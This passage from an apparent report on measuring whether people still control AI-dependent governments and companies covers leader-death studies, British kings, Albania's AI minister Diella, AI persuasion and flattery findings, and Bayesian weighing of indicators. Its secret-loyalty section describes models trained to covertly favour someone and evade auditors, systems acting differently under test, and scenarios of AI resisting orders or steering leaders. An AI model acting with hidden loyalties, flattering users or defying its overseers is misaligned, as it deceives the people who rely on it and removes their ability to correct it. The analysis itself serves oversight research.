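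In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which unrest or a bad economy might have provoked. They found 57 usable deaths among the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

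Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, so the average change was almost zero. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction:

J = (1/Z) Σ (POSTᵢ − PREᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²/T)

Z is the number of deaths. PREᵢ and POSTᵢ are average growth before and after death i, T is the number of years in each average, and σᵢ² is the usual year-to-year variance of growth in that country. The denominator is the squared change we would expect from chance alone, so J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. If a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, its five-year averages will typically differ by about 3.8 points even under the same leader.

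| Leaders | Deaths | J | Probability of a J this large by chance | Effect on yearly growth of a leader one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 6% | 1.5 percentage points |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2% | 2.1 percentage points |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% | None detected |

The effect was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties, while the deaths of autocrats in countries with parties made no detectable difference. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4 percent a year afterwards. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but Jones and Olken found no persuasive evidence that government spending, trade or war did. The result for democracies is based on only 22 deaths. A leader who has no visible effect on growth may also still have a large effect on other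 things.

An investigator could recalculate J for autocracies whose governments rely heavily on AI. Under elite capture, J should rise above 1.6, because even fewer people could restrain an autocrat with obedient AI systems than one without political parties. Under joint disempowerment, it should fall towards 1, because the same systems would run the country whoever held office.

Growth would be a poor measure here, since a capable AI system might produce rapid growth under any ruler. As with changes of company ownership, the investigator should choose policies on which the old and new rulers are known to disagree. Jones and Olken point out that their test can miss powerful leaders if each resembles the last, and a dictator's handpicked son may well want what his father wanted. Even if J fell, power might have moved to a party or an army council rather than to AI, so the investigator would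 also have to check whether policy changed when the government switched AI systems.

The main problem is how long this would take. Jones and Olken's sample included 29 autocrats' deaths over 56 years. By a rough calculation, an investigator would need about 50 deaths for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as theirs. At the rate in their sample, that would take almost a century, even if every autocracy adopted AI tomorrow.

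Other departures are more common. In the same data, 178 leaders left office because of term limits, usually on dates fixed well in advance. But most countries that enforce term limits also restrain their leaders in other ways, so the baseline effect is probably small. Mayors, governors and heads of agencies change more often and would provide hundreds of cases within a few years, though control over a city's buses is weak evidence of control over an army. Even with more cases, the method would reveal little about any particular leader. As *Leader Value Added* notes, Jones and Olken's finding that leaders matter in general has the same limit. To find out whether Fonseca herself is in charge, an investigator would have to rely mostly on the other three tests.

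### Kings who kept their thrones

Some rulers have lost nearly all their power without losing their titles. In the debate over *Gradual Disempowerment*, the participant who brought up Charles I and James II expects AI systems to take over some countries by force and the others to then surrender peacefully, as later British kings did after seeing what happened to those who resisted. The same participant suggested that persuasion was a quieter but less important cause. Kings and aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire, and some became sincerely convinced that they should have less power. If an AI system persuaded a president in this way, it would not need to defy her, because she would not give orders it opposed.

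The later decline of the British monarchy is well documented and includes something close to a repeated experiment. In December 1783, George III dismissed a government that had a majority in the House of Commons and made William Pitt prime minister. The Commons voted against Pitt for months, but he won the election of 1784 and stayed in office. In November 1834, William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government, which also had a majority, and made Robert Peel prime minister. Peel fell short of a majority in the election that followed and kept losing votes. He resigned in April 1835, and the king had to take Melbourne back.

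Two kings also tried to stop Catholics from sitting in Parliament. George III refused to allow it in 1801, Pitt resigned, and the plan went no further. George IV's ministers also resigned when he refused in 1829, but nobody else could form a government, so he asked them to return the same day. Catholics gained the right that spring.

Anyone who followed politics could have noticed these signs. The kind of royal decision that had lasted in 1784 was reversed within months in 1835, and a king who wanted new ministers could no longer find any. The causes were also visible. Since the 1780s, reforms had cut the number of government jobs and pensions the crown could give to loyal members of Parliament as rewards. In 1832, Parliament abolished 56 small boroughs, many of which had elected whomever a local patron chose.

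Other signs were misleading. Ministers still governed in the king's name, and the ceremonies hardly changed. No monarch had vetoed a bill since 1708, but George III still got his way in 1801, so the disuse of the veto did not show that the king had lost power. In 1780, the Commons had voted that the crown's influence was increasing and ought to be reduced. That looked correct in 1784, and only a comparison over several decades would have shown the decline.

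This history gives some support to both sides of the debate. William IV lost without bloodshed, which fits *Gradual Disempowerment*, but he lost in public, after giving an order that failed. The kings clashed with their ministers because they had strong views of their own. George III, for example, believed his coronation oath forbade him to give way on Catholic rights. The kings could also hear the other side from opposition politicians, who wanted to replace the ministers. A president who got both her facts and her opinions from one AI system would have no independent views and no one to give her the other side.

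A more basic problem with the comparison is that the kings lost their power to other rulers, namely ministers and members of Parliament, so powerful people continued to direct the British state. The kings' decline shows how an investigator might notice that a ruler's orders no longer count, but it is not an example of a state that people stopped directing.

### What Albania's AI minister does

Governments' publicly known uses of AI are still far from producing a state that its rulers no longer direct. In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often asked ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French competitor, for a second opinion. He still had his human advisers and could have stopped using either service at any time.

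Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his cabinet. Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). It would therefore have decided which companies received government contracts.

The decree appointing the cabinet gave Diella no such power. It did not list Diella among the ministers, and it made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot".

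Diella's role seems to have changed little since. In a later DW report, Semanaj still saw no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, the stated plan was for Diella to "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. Helping to evaluate bids is a much smaller job than awarding contracts. That autumn, the avatar presented a procurement reform by video. The script, quoted in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, mentions about 20,000 daily interactions with citizens who need documents and other services, but no contract that Diella has awarded.

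Albania could become more dependent on such systems. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, reports that Rama intends to rely heavily on AI to speed up Albania's entry into the EU, and mentions concerns about technological dependency. Diella uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. If either company withdrew it now, citizens would have more trouble getting documents, but ministers could still govern. If Diella evaluated every tender and the officials who used to do so had left, losing either supplier could stop the state from buying anything.

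For now, the people who run Diella deserve more attention than the software. Prosecutors are investigating the government agency that built it and, according to IntelliNews, accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes the irony that Rama had promised incorruptible tenders. Nobody has shown that Diella played any part. But if it ever scores bids, someone at such an agency could alter the scores and let the public blame or trust the machine. To find out who was deciding, an investigator would need the original bids, Diella's scores, a record of who could change them, and the final awards. The most useful tenders would be those in which Diella, the agency's officials and Rama each favored a different company.

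## When apparent control, or its absence, is misleading

If Albania's AI minister, Diella, favored one company for a public contract while officials and Prime Minister Rama each favored a different one, the result would show who decides, but only if Rama had formed his own opinion. If he had first asked Diella whom to favor, his choice could win every time even though he decided nothing. The other tests have similar weaknesses, because AI may have shaped what a leader wants, a system that seems to obey nobody may secretly serve someone, and leaders may lie about how much control they have. A leader may also look powerful only because she and her AI systems have not yet disagreed about anything important.

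### When AI shapes what leaders want

Dahl studied power in open disagreements, where one side wins and the other loses. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added that powerful people can keep an issue from coming up for a decision. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes added a "third dimension" of power, which is shaping what other people want so that they never object.

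Lukes discusses Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy. But the company took little open part in the debate, so someone counting its victories in the town council would have found hardly any.

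An AI adviser could have this kind of power over a minister. Suppose she opposes a river diversion on Monday, reads the AI's forecasts, and supports the diversion by Friday. It goes ahead, and the record shows that she got what she wanted.

Critics of Lukes object that observers can dismiss any opinion they dislike as the product of somebody's power. Positions the minister wrote down before the AI system advised her are a safeguard against this.

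In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic at the time of the study, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers consider a conversation disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the potential for these effects, using Claude to classify the conversations.

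About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. In 0.048 percent, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they had acted in ways that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. Conversations about relationships were much riskier than those about software.

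In the conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude seldom made up facts. More often it enthusiastically endorsed what users already thought, and they returned for more validation. Most of those who adopted false beliefs showed no regret. In a separate set of conversations, users gave above-average ratings to those in which a user had adopted a false belief.

A leader's satisfaction with her AI adviser is weak evidence that it serves her well. If she tries three systems and keeps the one she likes best, she may end up with the one that flatters her most. Flattery could badly distort her picture of the world. But it would usually push her further in the direction she already favored, so flattery alone would not mean that the system was pursuing its own aims.

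A system that argued for something she opposed would be more worrying. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can persuade people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

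The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost this lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length.

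The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

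### Would leaders be harder to influence?

Presidents should be harder to persuade than these participants, who were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about policies they had no power over, with nobody arguing the other side. A president who wants to divert a river will hear objections from a finance minister who would rather spend the money elsewhere and from an opposition party that wants to replace her. She also has years of practice at listening to people who want something from her. Persuasion that shifts survey answers by 13 points might therefore rarely change what she signs.

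But knowing more about an issue gave participants only a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The fading may not protect a president much either. If she signs the order on Thursday, she has to stay persuaded only until then, and the river will stay diverted after she has forgotten why she agreed. She might also talk to the system every day, and researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

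Having many advisers helps protect a president from being misled only if they get their information independently. Suppose a president has eight advisers, and a misleading forecast has a 30 percent chance of fooling each of them. If they check the forecast separately, the chance that it fools all eight is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. If all eight rely on the same AI summary, the chance could be close to 30 percent. An investigator should find out where each adviser gets her information before concluding that a president is well protected.

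The percentages in Sharma and colleagues' study are also a poor guide to the risk for presidents. Consumers may ask about a breakup or a line of code, and a one-in-1,300 risk per conversation would mean something quite different for a ruler who has fifty consequential conversations a week. The studies show that AI can flatter people into false beliefs and out-argue experts in a short text conversation, but not how often either would happen to a leader advised by a cabinet. The best way to find out would be to repeat the persuasion experiment with senior officials, realistic decisions and rival advisers.

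### Good reasons and manipulation

A minister who changes her mind after reading a forecast may simply have learned something. Changing a leader's mind is part of a good adviser's job. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering, and compare it to seeing a doctor, who has great influence over patients but is supposed to use it for their benefit.

One test is whether the minister would keep her new opinion if she knew how the system had changed it. She would if it had given her good reasons, but she would probably want to reconsider if she learned that it had invented the forecast or left out the one report that supported her original view.

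Suppose the minister writes down her opinion on 100 decisions before she sees any AI advice. The system's advice differs from her opinion on 40 of them, and after its briefings she adopts its recommendation on 34 of those 40. Either an excellent adviser or a very manipulative one could produce this record.

The investigator gives the 34 decisions to a panel of qualified people who have not seen the briefings. The panel gets the original records and hears an advocate for each side. If the panel agrees with the system on 30 of the decisions, the system probably gave the minister good reasons, but if it agrees on only 9, the minister should worry. The investigator can also check the briefings' claims, tell the minister which were false or left out something important, and ask her to decide again.

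As another check, an investigator can have the system argue for a proposal to half of a group of officials and against it to the other half. If it shifts the two halves' opinions equally far in opposite directions, those opinions depend more on which side it takes than on the proposal's merits. The check should use practice decisions, and the investigator should tell the officials afterwards what she did.

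These checks work better for facts than for values. A panel can establish how many towns would lose their water, but not how much the minister should care about those towns. On questions of value, the investigator can compare the minister's new opinion with commitments she made before the system advised her, and ask her again some months later. A change would call for an explanation but would not prove manipulation, because she might have changed her values for her own reasons.

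### Systems that secretly serve someone

In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a US president proposes to block a merger between two large AI companies, Apex and Paradox. A government council's AI systems produce economic models that predict collapse if she goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. All the council's systems run on Apex technology and further Apex's interests in ways that weaker AI systems cannot detect. Apex's executives would be getting what they wanted, even though the president might conclude that no human could resist the AI systems.

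Such a system has a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term for a model that somebody has intentionally caused to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing it. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that systems with secret loyalties could pass them on to the systems they help build. The loyalty could then reach an army's AI systems years later, when few people remember who trained the original model.

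Researchers have already built simple versions of secretly loyal AI models. According to the LessWrong post *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained openly available Qwen models to favor someone under specific conditions. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could question these models but not look inside them could not tell them from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

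No public case shows a deliberate secret loyalty in a widely used AI system, but one model has behaved somewhat as if it had one. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views in this way. The LessWrong post reports that xAI acknowledged the behavior and called it unintended. If it was unintended, it does not meet Forethought's definition of a secret loyalty. Users could also see the searches, which a system designed to hide its loyalty would not have displayed.

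Concealed loyalty can look almost exactly like joint disempowerment. Suppose the president and every known founder order a halt to the river diversion, but the planning system finds ways to keep digging. Attempts to reverse its decisions fail, owners can't get their money out, and replacing the chief executive changes nothing. But an investor named Grant, whom nobody suspects, arranged for the system to protect her stake in the data centers. It would stop digging if she told it to, so she has captured power that the rest of the elite has lost.

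The pattern of failures may expose Grant. A system loyal to her has no reason to resist orders that don't affect her, so it would carry out most of the president's orders. An investigator could give the system 100 pairs of tenders that are identical except that one bidder in each pair belongs to Grant. If her ownership doesn't affect the system's choices, it should favor her company about 50 times. It would favor her company 70 times or more by chance in only about one in 25,000 tests.

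The investigator needs a result that extreme because she doesn't know whom to suspect. Favoring somebody at least 60 times out of 100 would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, so if she tested 1,000 rich or powerful people, she would wrongly suspect about 28 of them.

Matched tenders would still miss a loyalty that activates only in a narrow situation, such as a vote to seize Grant's company. The investigator should also examine who could change the system's training data and instructions, and whether those people have financial ties to anyone who benefits from its failures. She could also have another developer, with no access to the first one's models or data, build a replacement. If the pattern disappeared, that would show that the old system caused the failures, but not whether it served Grant or its own aims. To find that out, she would have to check whether the old system's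 behavior changed when Grant's interests did, for example after Grant sold her stake.

Some AI systems may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good test results do not guarantee the same behavior in ordinary use.

### What leaders say about their own control

Asking leaders whether they are in control is easy but reveals little. Suppose nine in ten leaders who have control would say they have it, and eight in ten who have lost it would say the same. A leader's claim to be in control then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

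Leaders may claim that people are in charge because that is what customers, voters and investors want to hear. For example, naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. The company said it used the tool as a guide, not to make coverage decisions. But in November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's prediction, and that staff who strayed from it risked losing their jobs.

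If STAT's account is right, the company exaggerated how much freedom its staff had. That doesn't mean the executives had lost control, because the target was theirs and they could have dropped it. Like Cigna's batch denials, the arrangement took judgment away from employees and left it with their bosses.

Leaders can also blame an algorithm for results they controlled. In August 2020, after England's exam grades caused an uproar, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But in March, his education secretary had directed the exam regulator to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years' as far as possible. The algorithm did roughly what ministers had asked for, and they withdrew it within days when they wanted to. They controlled both its purpose and its removal, although they may not have foreseen how unfair the results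 would look.

Companies have tried similar defenses in court. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travelers, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and remarked that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's own website, and the airline could have corrected it or taken it down.

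Rama had a different reason to exaggerate the machine's role. He had promised tenders that could not be corrupted, and an AI minister fitted that promise, but the decree appointing his cabinet gave Diella no power to award tenders.

In each case, the more reliable evidence was what a leader had done or ordered, such as a staff target, a written direction, a withdrawal or a decree. Investigators should look for records made before anyone had a reason to assign blame. They can also compare what a leader tells different audiences. If a chief executive assures investors that she directs every important decision, then tells a court that no one could have predicted what her system would do, she has probably misled one of them.

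Statements that harm the speaker deserve more weight. An executive who admits before a share sale that she cannot stop her company's AI agents has little to gain, unless she hopes for a government rescue or protection from lawsuits. But even an honest leader can be wrong. A minister whose views come from her AI system would sincerely believe she was in charge.

### Control that nobody has tested

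As long as a leader and her AI systems want the same things, nobody sees what would happen if they didn't, so her control could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

This agreement could last for years. Developers train AI systems to please the people who use them, and a system with aims of its own may have no reason to resist an order that barely interferes with those aims. President Fonseca might get her way every time on ambassadors, school meals and the route of a new railway. Then a drought comes, and she orders the data centers to give up a third of their electricity so that the towns can pump water. Her hundreds of earlier successes give her almost no evidence about whether the systems will accept this order.

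David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a similar delay in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI advice, and thinks this could make governments work better at first and leave voters feeling better represented. People might live well for a long time while a machine economy grew around them. Conflict would come later, when land or energy became scarce and people had to compete with the machines for it. Politicians would promise to keep humans in charge, but those promises would fail when someone tried to carry them out.

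Duvenaud's story could happen even if every AI system does what its operator wants, because he expects competition to constrain governments anyway. He admits that he has no conclusive account of how people would end up with nothing, and that they might keep a small share of the wealth forever. His story is therefore more useful as a reason not to rely on a quiet period than as a prediction of what will follow it.

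The quiet period matters because dependence can grow in the meantime. Suppose serious conflicts between a minister and her planning system occur at random, once every ten years on average. The probability that none occurs in the first seven years is

e^(−7/10) ≈ 0.50.

By the seventh year, the ministry whose engineers were leaving had too few left to return quickly to human planning. The minister there would have about an even chance of seeing no serious conflict before then. More frequent conflicts would make an early warning more likely, but an adviser that kept her from wanting anything it opposed would make conflicts rarer.

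Investigators therefore shouldn't wait for a crisis. Reversal drills and planted-error tests can create disagreements early, while people can still do the work without AI. Drills and tests that involve money, energy or force are the most useful, because a system or a competitor may have something to lose. Investigators should also keep a list of proposals that the leader dropped after receiving AI advice, like the president's plan to block the merger. These proposals never become orders, so a count of failed orders would miss them.

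An investigator who has seen no serious conflict between a leader and her AI system should describe the leader's control as untested, and give the date on which she last got a costly order carried out against the system's advice. If she has got what she wants for thirty years, the system may well be faithful, but it may also never have had a reason to refuse her. Davidson's view of delegation suggests an objection to going further, since it seems unreasonable to say that she has no control merely because nobody has tested it. Forcing artificial conflicts on a faithful system would waste time and occasionally do harm.

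## Combining the indicators into a judgement

An investigator will usually have only a few results, most of them weak. She may know that a president refuses few AI recommendations and that most of the president's attempts to undo AI-driven decisions have failed, but not who really directs the army. To judge which outcome is more likely, she has to work out how much each result should change her mind.

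### How much one observation should count

The investigator can use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under elite capture divided by its probability under joint disempowerment. She multiplies her odds by it:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | capture) / P(observation | joint disempowerment)

An analyst who gives odds of 2:1 thinks capture is twice as likely as joint disempowerment. Suppose a president would have a low override rate with probability 0.72 under capture and 0.90 under joint disempowerment. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.8, so observing a low rate would move the analyst's odds from 2:1 to 1.6:1.

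People often ask whether an observation fits what they already believe, and almost anything can. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, designed a method to counter this habit. In his *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, analysts with different perspectives first brainstorm possible explanations together, because people are poor at thinking of them all and can't choose one that isn't on the list. The analysts then draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and ask how well each piece of evidence separates the hypotheses, which Heuer calls its "diagnosticity". A fever has little diagnosticity, since a doctor can tell from it that a patient is ill but not which illness she has.

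SANS Internet Storm Center's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)* describes the later steps. Analysts rate the credibility and relevance of each item of evidence, delete items with no diagnostic value, and try to disprove hypotheses rather than confirm them. They also check how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items. Dhami and colleagues (2019) say the method is meant to reduce confirmation bias, and cite the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of an intelligence failure.

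Heuer's list of hypotheses is useful because elite capture and joint disempowerment are not the only explanations. AI systems may be serving leaders faithfully in a country whose citizens still have influence. Control may also have passed to disobedient officials, a foreign supplier or a hidden beneficiary. But a matrix that records only "consistent" or "inconsistent" weights weak and strong clues equally. Likelihood ratios avoid this, although they require probabilities that nobody has measured. I think rough numbers are still worth writing down, because a critic can then say which ones she disputes.

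### The indicators side by side

| Indicator | Under elite capture | Under joint disempowerment | Under faithful delegation with citizens still influential | Main confounder | Do data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share of income | Falls | Falls | May fall | Ordinary economic change | Yes |
| Citizens' influence on policy | Low | Low | High | Citizens and the elite often agree | Partly |
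| Top group's review of major decisions | May fall, but leaders can resume it | Falls, and leaders cannot resume it | May fall, but leaders can resume it | Leaders may simply prefer to delegate | No |
| Leaders' refusals in conflict cases, minus their refusals in other cases | High | Near zero, with many conflict cases | High | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Only for frontline staff |
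| Success rate of attempted reversals | High | Low | High, including reversals that citizens demand | Disobedient officials | A few incidents, no drills |
| Owners' cash withdrawals and votes | Usually take effect | Fail repeatedly | Take effect, within the law | Rulers may have taken the owners' power | Partly |
| Completion of rulers' orders against AI advice | About as high as before AI | Much lower than before AI | High, within limits set by courts and parliament | The AI system may rightly advise against hard projects | No |
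| Change in policy under a new ruler with different aims | Large | Small | Follows elections | A party or army may hold power | Only from before AI |
| Moving a public service to another AI supplier | Works, or a person blocks it | Fails even though everyone cooperates | Works | Contracts and missing skills | No |

The entries for elite capture assume that rulers share the captured power. If only owners had captured it, rulers' orders might fail while owners' withdrawals still succeeded.

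The rows about leaders look much the same under faithful delegation with influential citizens as under elite capture, because leaders are in control in both cases. Only citizens' influence clearly separates the two. An investigator who thoroughly tested whether the president was in control, but never examined citizens' influence, could therefore rule out joint disempowerment and still miss that the country was a healthy democracy.

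### A worked example with invented numbers

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose an investigator assessing a national government starts with odds of 2:1 in favor of capture. She then learns three things.

- The labor share of income is falling. Both outcomes predict this equally, so the ratio is 1.
- The president and ministers have a low override rate. The ratio is 0.8.
- The leaders seriously attempt five reversals, and two succeed.

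She assumes that each attempt would succeed with probability 0.8 under capture and 0.2 under joint disempowerment. There are ten ways for exactly two of five attempts to succeed, so the probabilities of her result are:

Under capture: 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.0512

Under joint disempowerment: 10 × 0.2² × 0.8³ = 0.2048

The ratio is 0.0512 / 0.2048 = 0.25. Her final odds are 2 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, or 0.4:1. If these are the only two possibilities, the probability of joint disempowerment is 1 / 1.4, or about 71 percent.

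Heuer would have her check which assumptions this depends on.

| What changes | Odds of capture to joint disempowerment | Probability of joint disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4:1 | 71% |
| Starting odds are 1:1 | 0.2:1 | 83% |
| Starting odds are 5:1 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Ratio for the low override rate is 0.5 | 0.25:1 | 80% |
| Three reversals succeed instead of two | 6.4:1 | 14% |
| Reversals succeed 60% of the time under capture | 1.8:1 | 36% |
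| Success rates are 60% under capture and 40% under joint disempowerment | 1.07:1 | 48% |

The override rate barely affects the result, but one more successful reversal would have lowered it from 71 percent to 14 percent. Five attempts are too few to support a confident answer. The investigator should also closely examine any attempt she could have classified differently, such as an order that staff carried out but that lapsed after eleven months.

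The assumed success rate under capture matters almost as much. Leaders who are firmly in charge still fail at some reversals, because officials delay and some things are hard to undo. If they succeed only 60 percent of the time, two successes in five attempts are slightly more likely under capture than under joint disempowerment. The investigator should estimate this rate from reversals that leaders attempted before AI, but nobody has collected a sample of those.

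The 71 percent also depends on capture and joint disempowerment being the only possibilities. Suppose she adds a third, faithful delegation with influential citizens, and starts with odds of 2:1:3 for capture, joint disempowerment and faithful delegation. She expects the same override and reversal results under faithful delegation as under capture, but thinks a falling labor share is only half as likely. Joint disempowerment then comes to about 59 percent, capture to 24 and faithful delegation to 18. The odds between capture and joint disempowerment are still 0.4:1, but both are less likely than before. The labor share now also affects the result, because it counts against faithful delegation.

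### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each observation adds something new once the others are known. For two observations A and B under a hypothesis H, the rule is:

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H)

Suppose the investigator also finds that the president has stopped reading files on major projects. She gives this a probability of 0.4 under capture and 0.8 under joint disempowerment, a ratio of 0.5. A president who doesn't read the files will refuse almost nothing, whoever is in control. Once she knows the files go unread, a low override rate has a probability of perhaps 0.95 under both outcomes, so its ratio is 1. The two observations together therefore have a ratio of 0.5. If she multiplied this by the ratio of 0.8 she earlier gave the low override rate, she would count part of the evidence twice.

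The five reversals could also overlap, as drills within one ministry can. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, the five would provide less evidence than two independent ones. A rough correction raises the ratio from 0.25 to about 0.63, which lowers the probability of joint disempowerment in the original example from 71 to about 50 percent.

An analyst could group the indicators by what might cause them, such as a leader's lack of time or one supplier's software, and use only the most informative indicator from each group. She would lose a little information, but she would no longer become nearly certain by counting one fact ten times.

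Failures in different parts of society, such as companies and ministries, may also not be fully separate pieces of evidence. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence over the economy, culture or the state to spread to the other two, and recommend tracking these interactions, including AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation.

### Separate judgments for companies and states

An investigator should not pool results from companies with results from governments. If the president had taken over an AI company, its shareholders' failed withdrawals would count as evidence for joint disempowerment in a combined calculation, even though the president had just gained power.

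An analyst should estimate the probability that owners have lost control and the probability that rulers have, using separate tests for each, and then ask how the two losses are related. Suppose the estimates are 70 and 50 percent. The probability that both groups have lost control can't be above 50 percent or below 20 percent, because 70 and 50 add up to 20 more than 100. If the two losses were independent, it would be 35 percent.

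The answer will be near 20 percent if rulers are gaining what owners lose, and near 50 percent if companies and ministries both depend on the same AI system and nobody can redirect it. The investigator therefore needs to know who supplies whom, and whether officials gained control of a company when its owners lost it. She also needs to assess each country separately, since one government may keep control of its AI systems while its neighbor loses it.

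### When capture comes before loss

A judgment needs to state the date it applies to, because an elite could capture power in 2030 and lose it in 2038. Successful reversals in 2030 would be good evidence that leaders were in control that year, but weak evidence about whether they would stay in control, because reversals would succeed whether the capture was lasting or temporary.

Suppose the investigator was 90 percent sure of elite capture in 2030, and suppose, again purely for illustration, that a captured system has a 5 percent chance each year of slipping out of the elite's control. Without new evidence, her confidence in 2040 that the elite is still in control should be:

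0.90 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

An analyst should not combine results from different years as if the situation had stayed the same. If five attempted reversals succeeded in 2030 and five failed in 2040, she should report the decline, because the average success rate of 50 percent describes neither year.

To judge whether capture is likely to last, the investigator can check whether leaders are keeping their skilled staff, second supplier and independent inspectors. If all three are disappearing while the president still passes every reversal test, she would report elite capture now and a growing risk that the leaders will later lose power along with everyone else.

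### The cells that evidence fills in December 2026

The labor share doesn't affect this judgement because its ratio is 1. The table lists the section that covers the evidence for each remaining group of indicators.

| Indicator and section | AI companies and owners | Governments and rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the top group (Measuring how many decisions people really review) | **Empty.** At one software company, the share of code changes with a human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, but that is frontline work | **Empty** |
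| Refusals in conflict cases (Interpreting how often AI recommendations are overridden) | **Empty** for executives. Paid testers of a coding agent refused 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands | **Empty** for presidents and ministers. Studies cover judges and child-welfare screeners |
| Reversals (Testing whether leaders can reverse what AI systems have done) | Partly filled: OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, mostly by their own accounts | **Empty** for modern AI. Britain and Australia withdrew simpler algorithms |
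| Withdrawals, votes and influence on policy (Testing whether wealth still gives control) | **Empty** for companies run by AI. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, people reversed the board's decision | Partly filled: Kazakhstan's government has lost no visible control over its wealth fund |
| Orders against advice, changes of ruler and changes of supplier (Testing whether rulers still direct the state) | Does not apply | **Empty.** Albania's AI minister has no known power to award contracts |

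The training pauses are the only direct evidence in the table about whether leaders can stop powerful modern AI systems. They favor the view that leaders are in control, but I would give them a ratio only slightly above 1, because executives in 2026 could probably pause their own training even if they were going to lose control by 2040.

An empty cell should get a ratio of 1, even if a frontline result is available. A missing result can still be informative if somebody refused to allow the test. But a company might refuse in order to protect trade secrets, so the investigator should ask how likely the refusal was under each outcome before she counts it.

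### Who could collect the missing data

Embedded evaluators have better access to AI companies than any other outsiders. They are independent researchers, and in September 2026 Anthropic agreed to let them work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, but the two programs have turned out quite differently.

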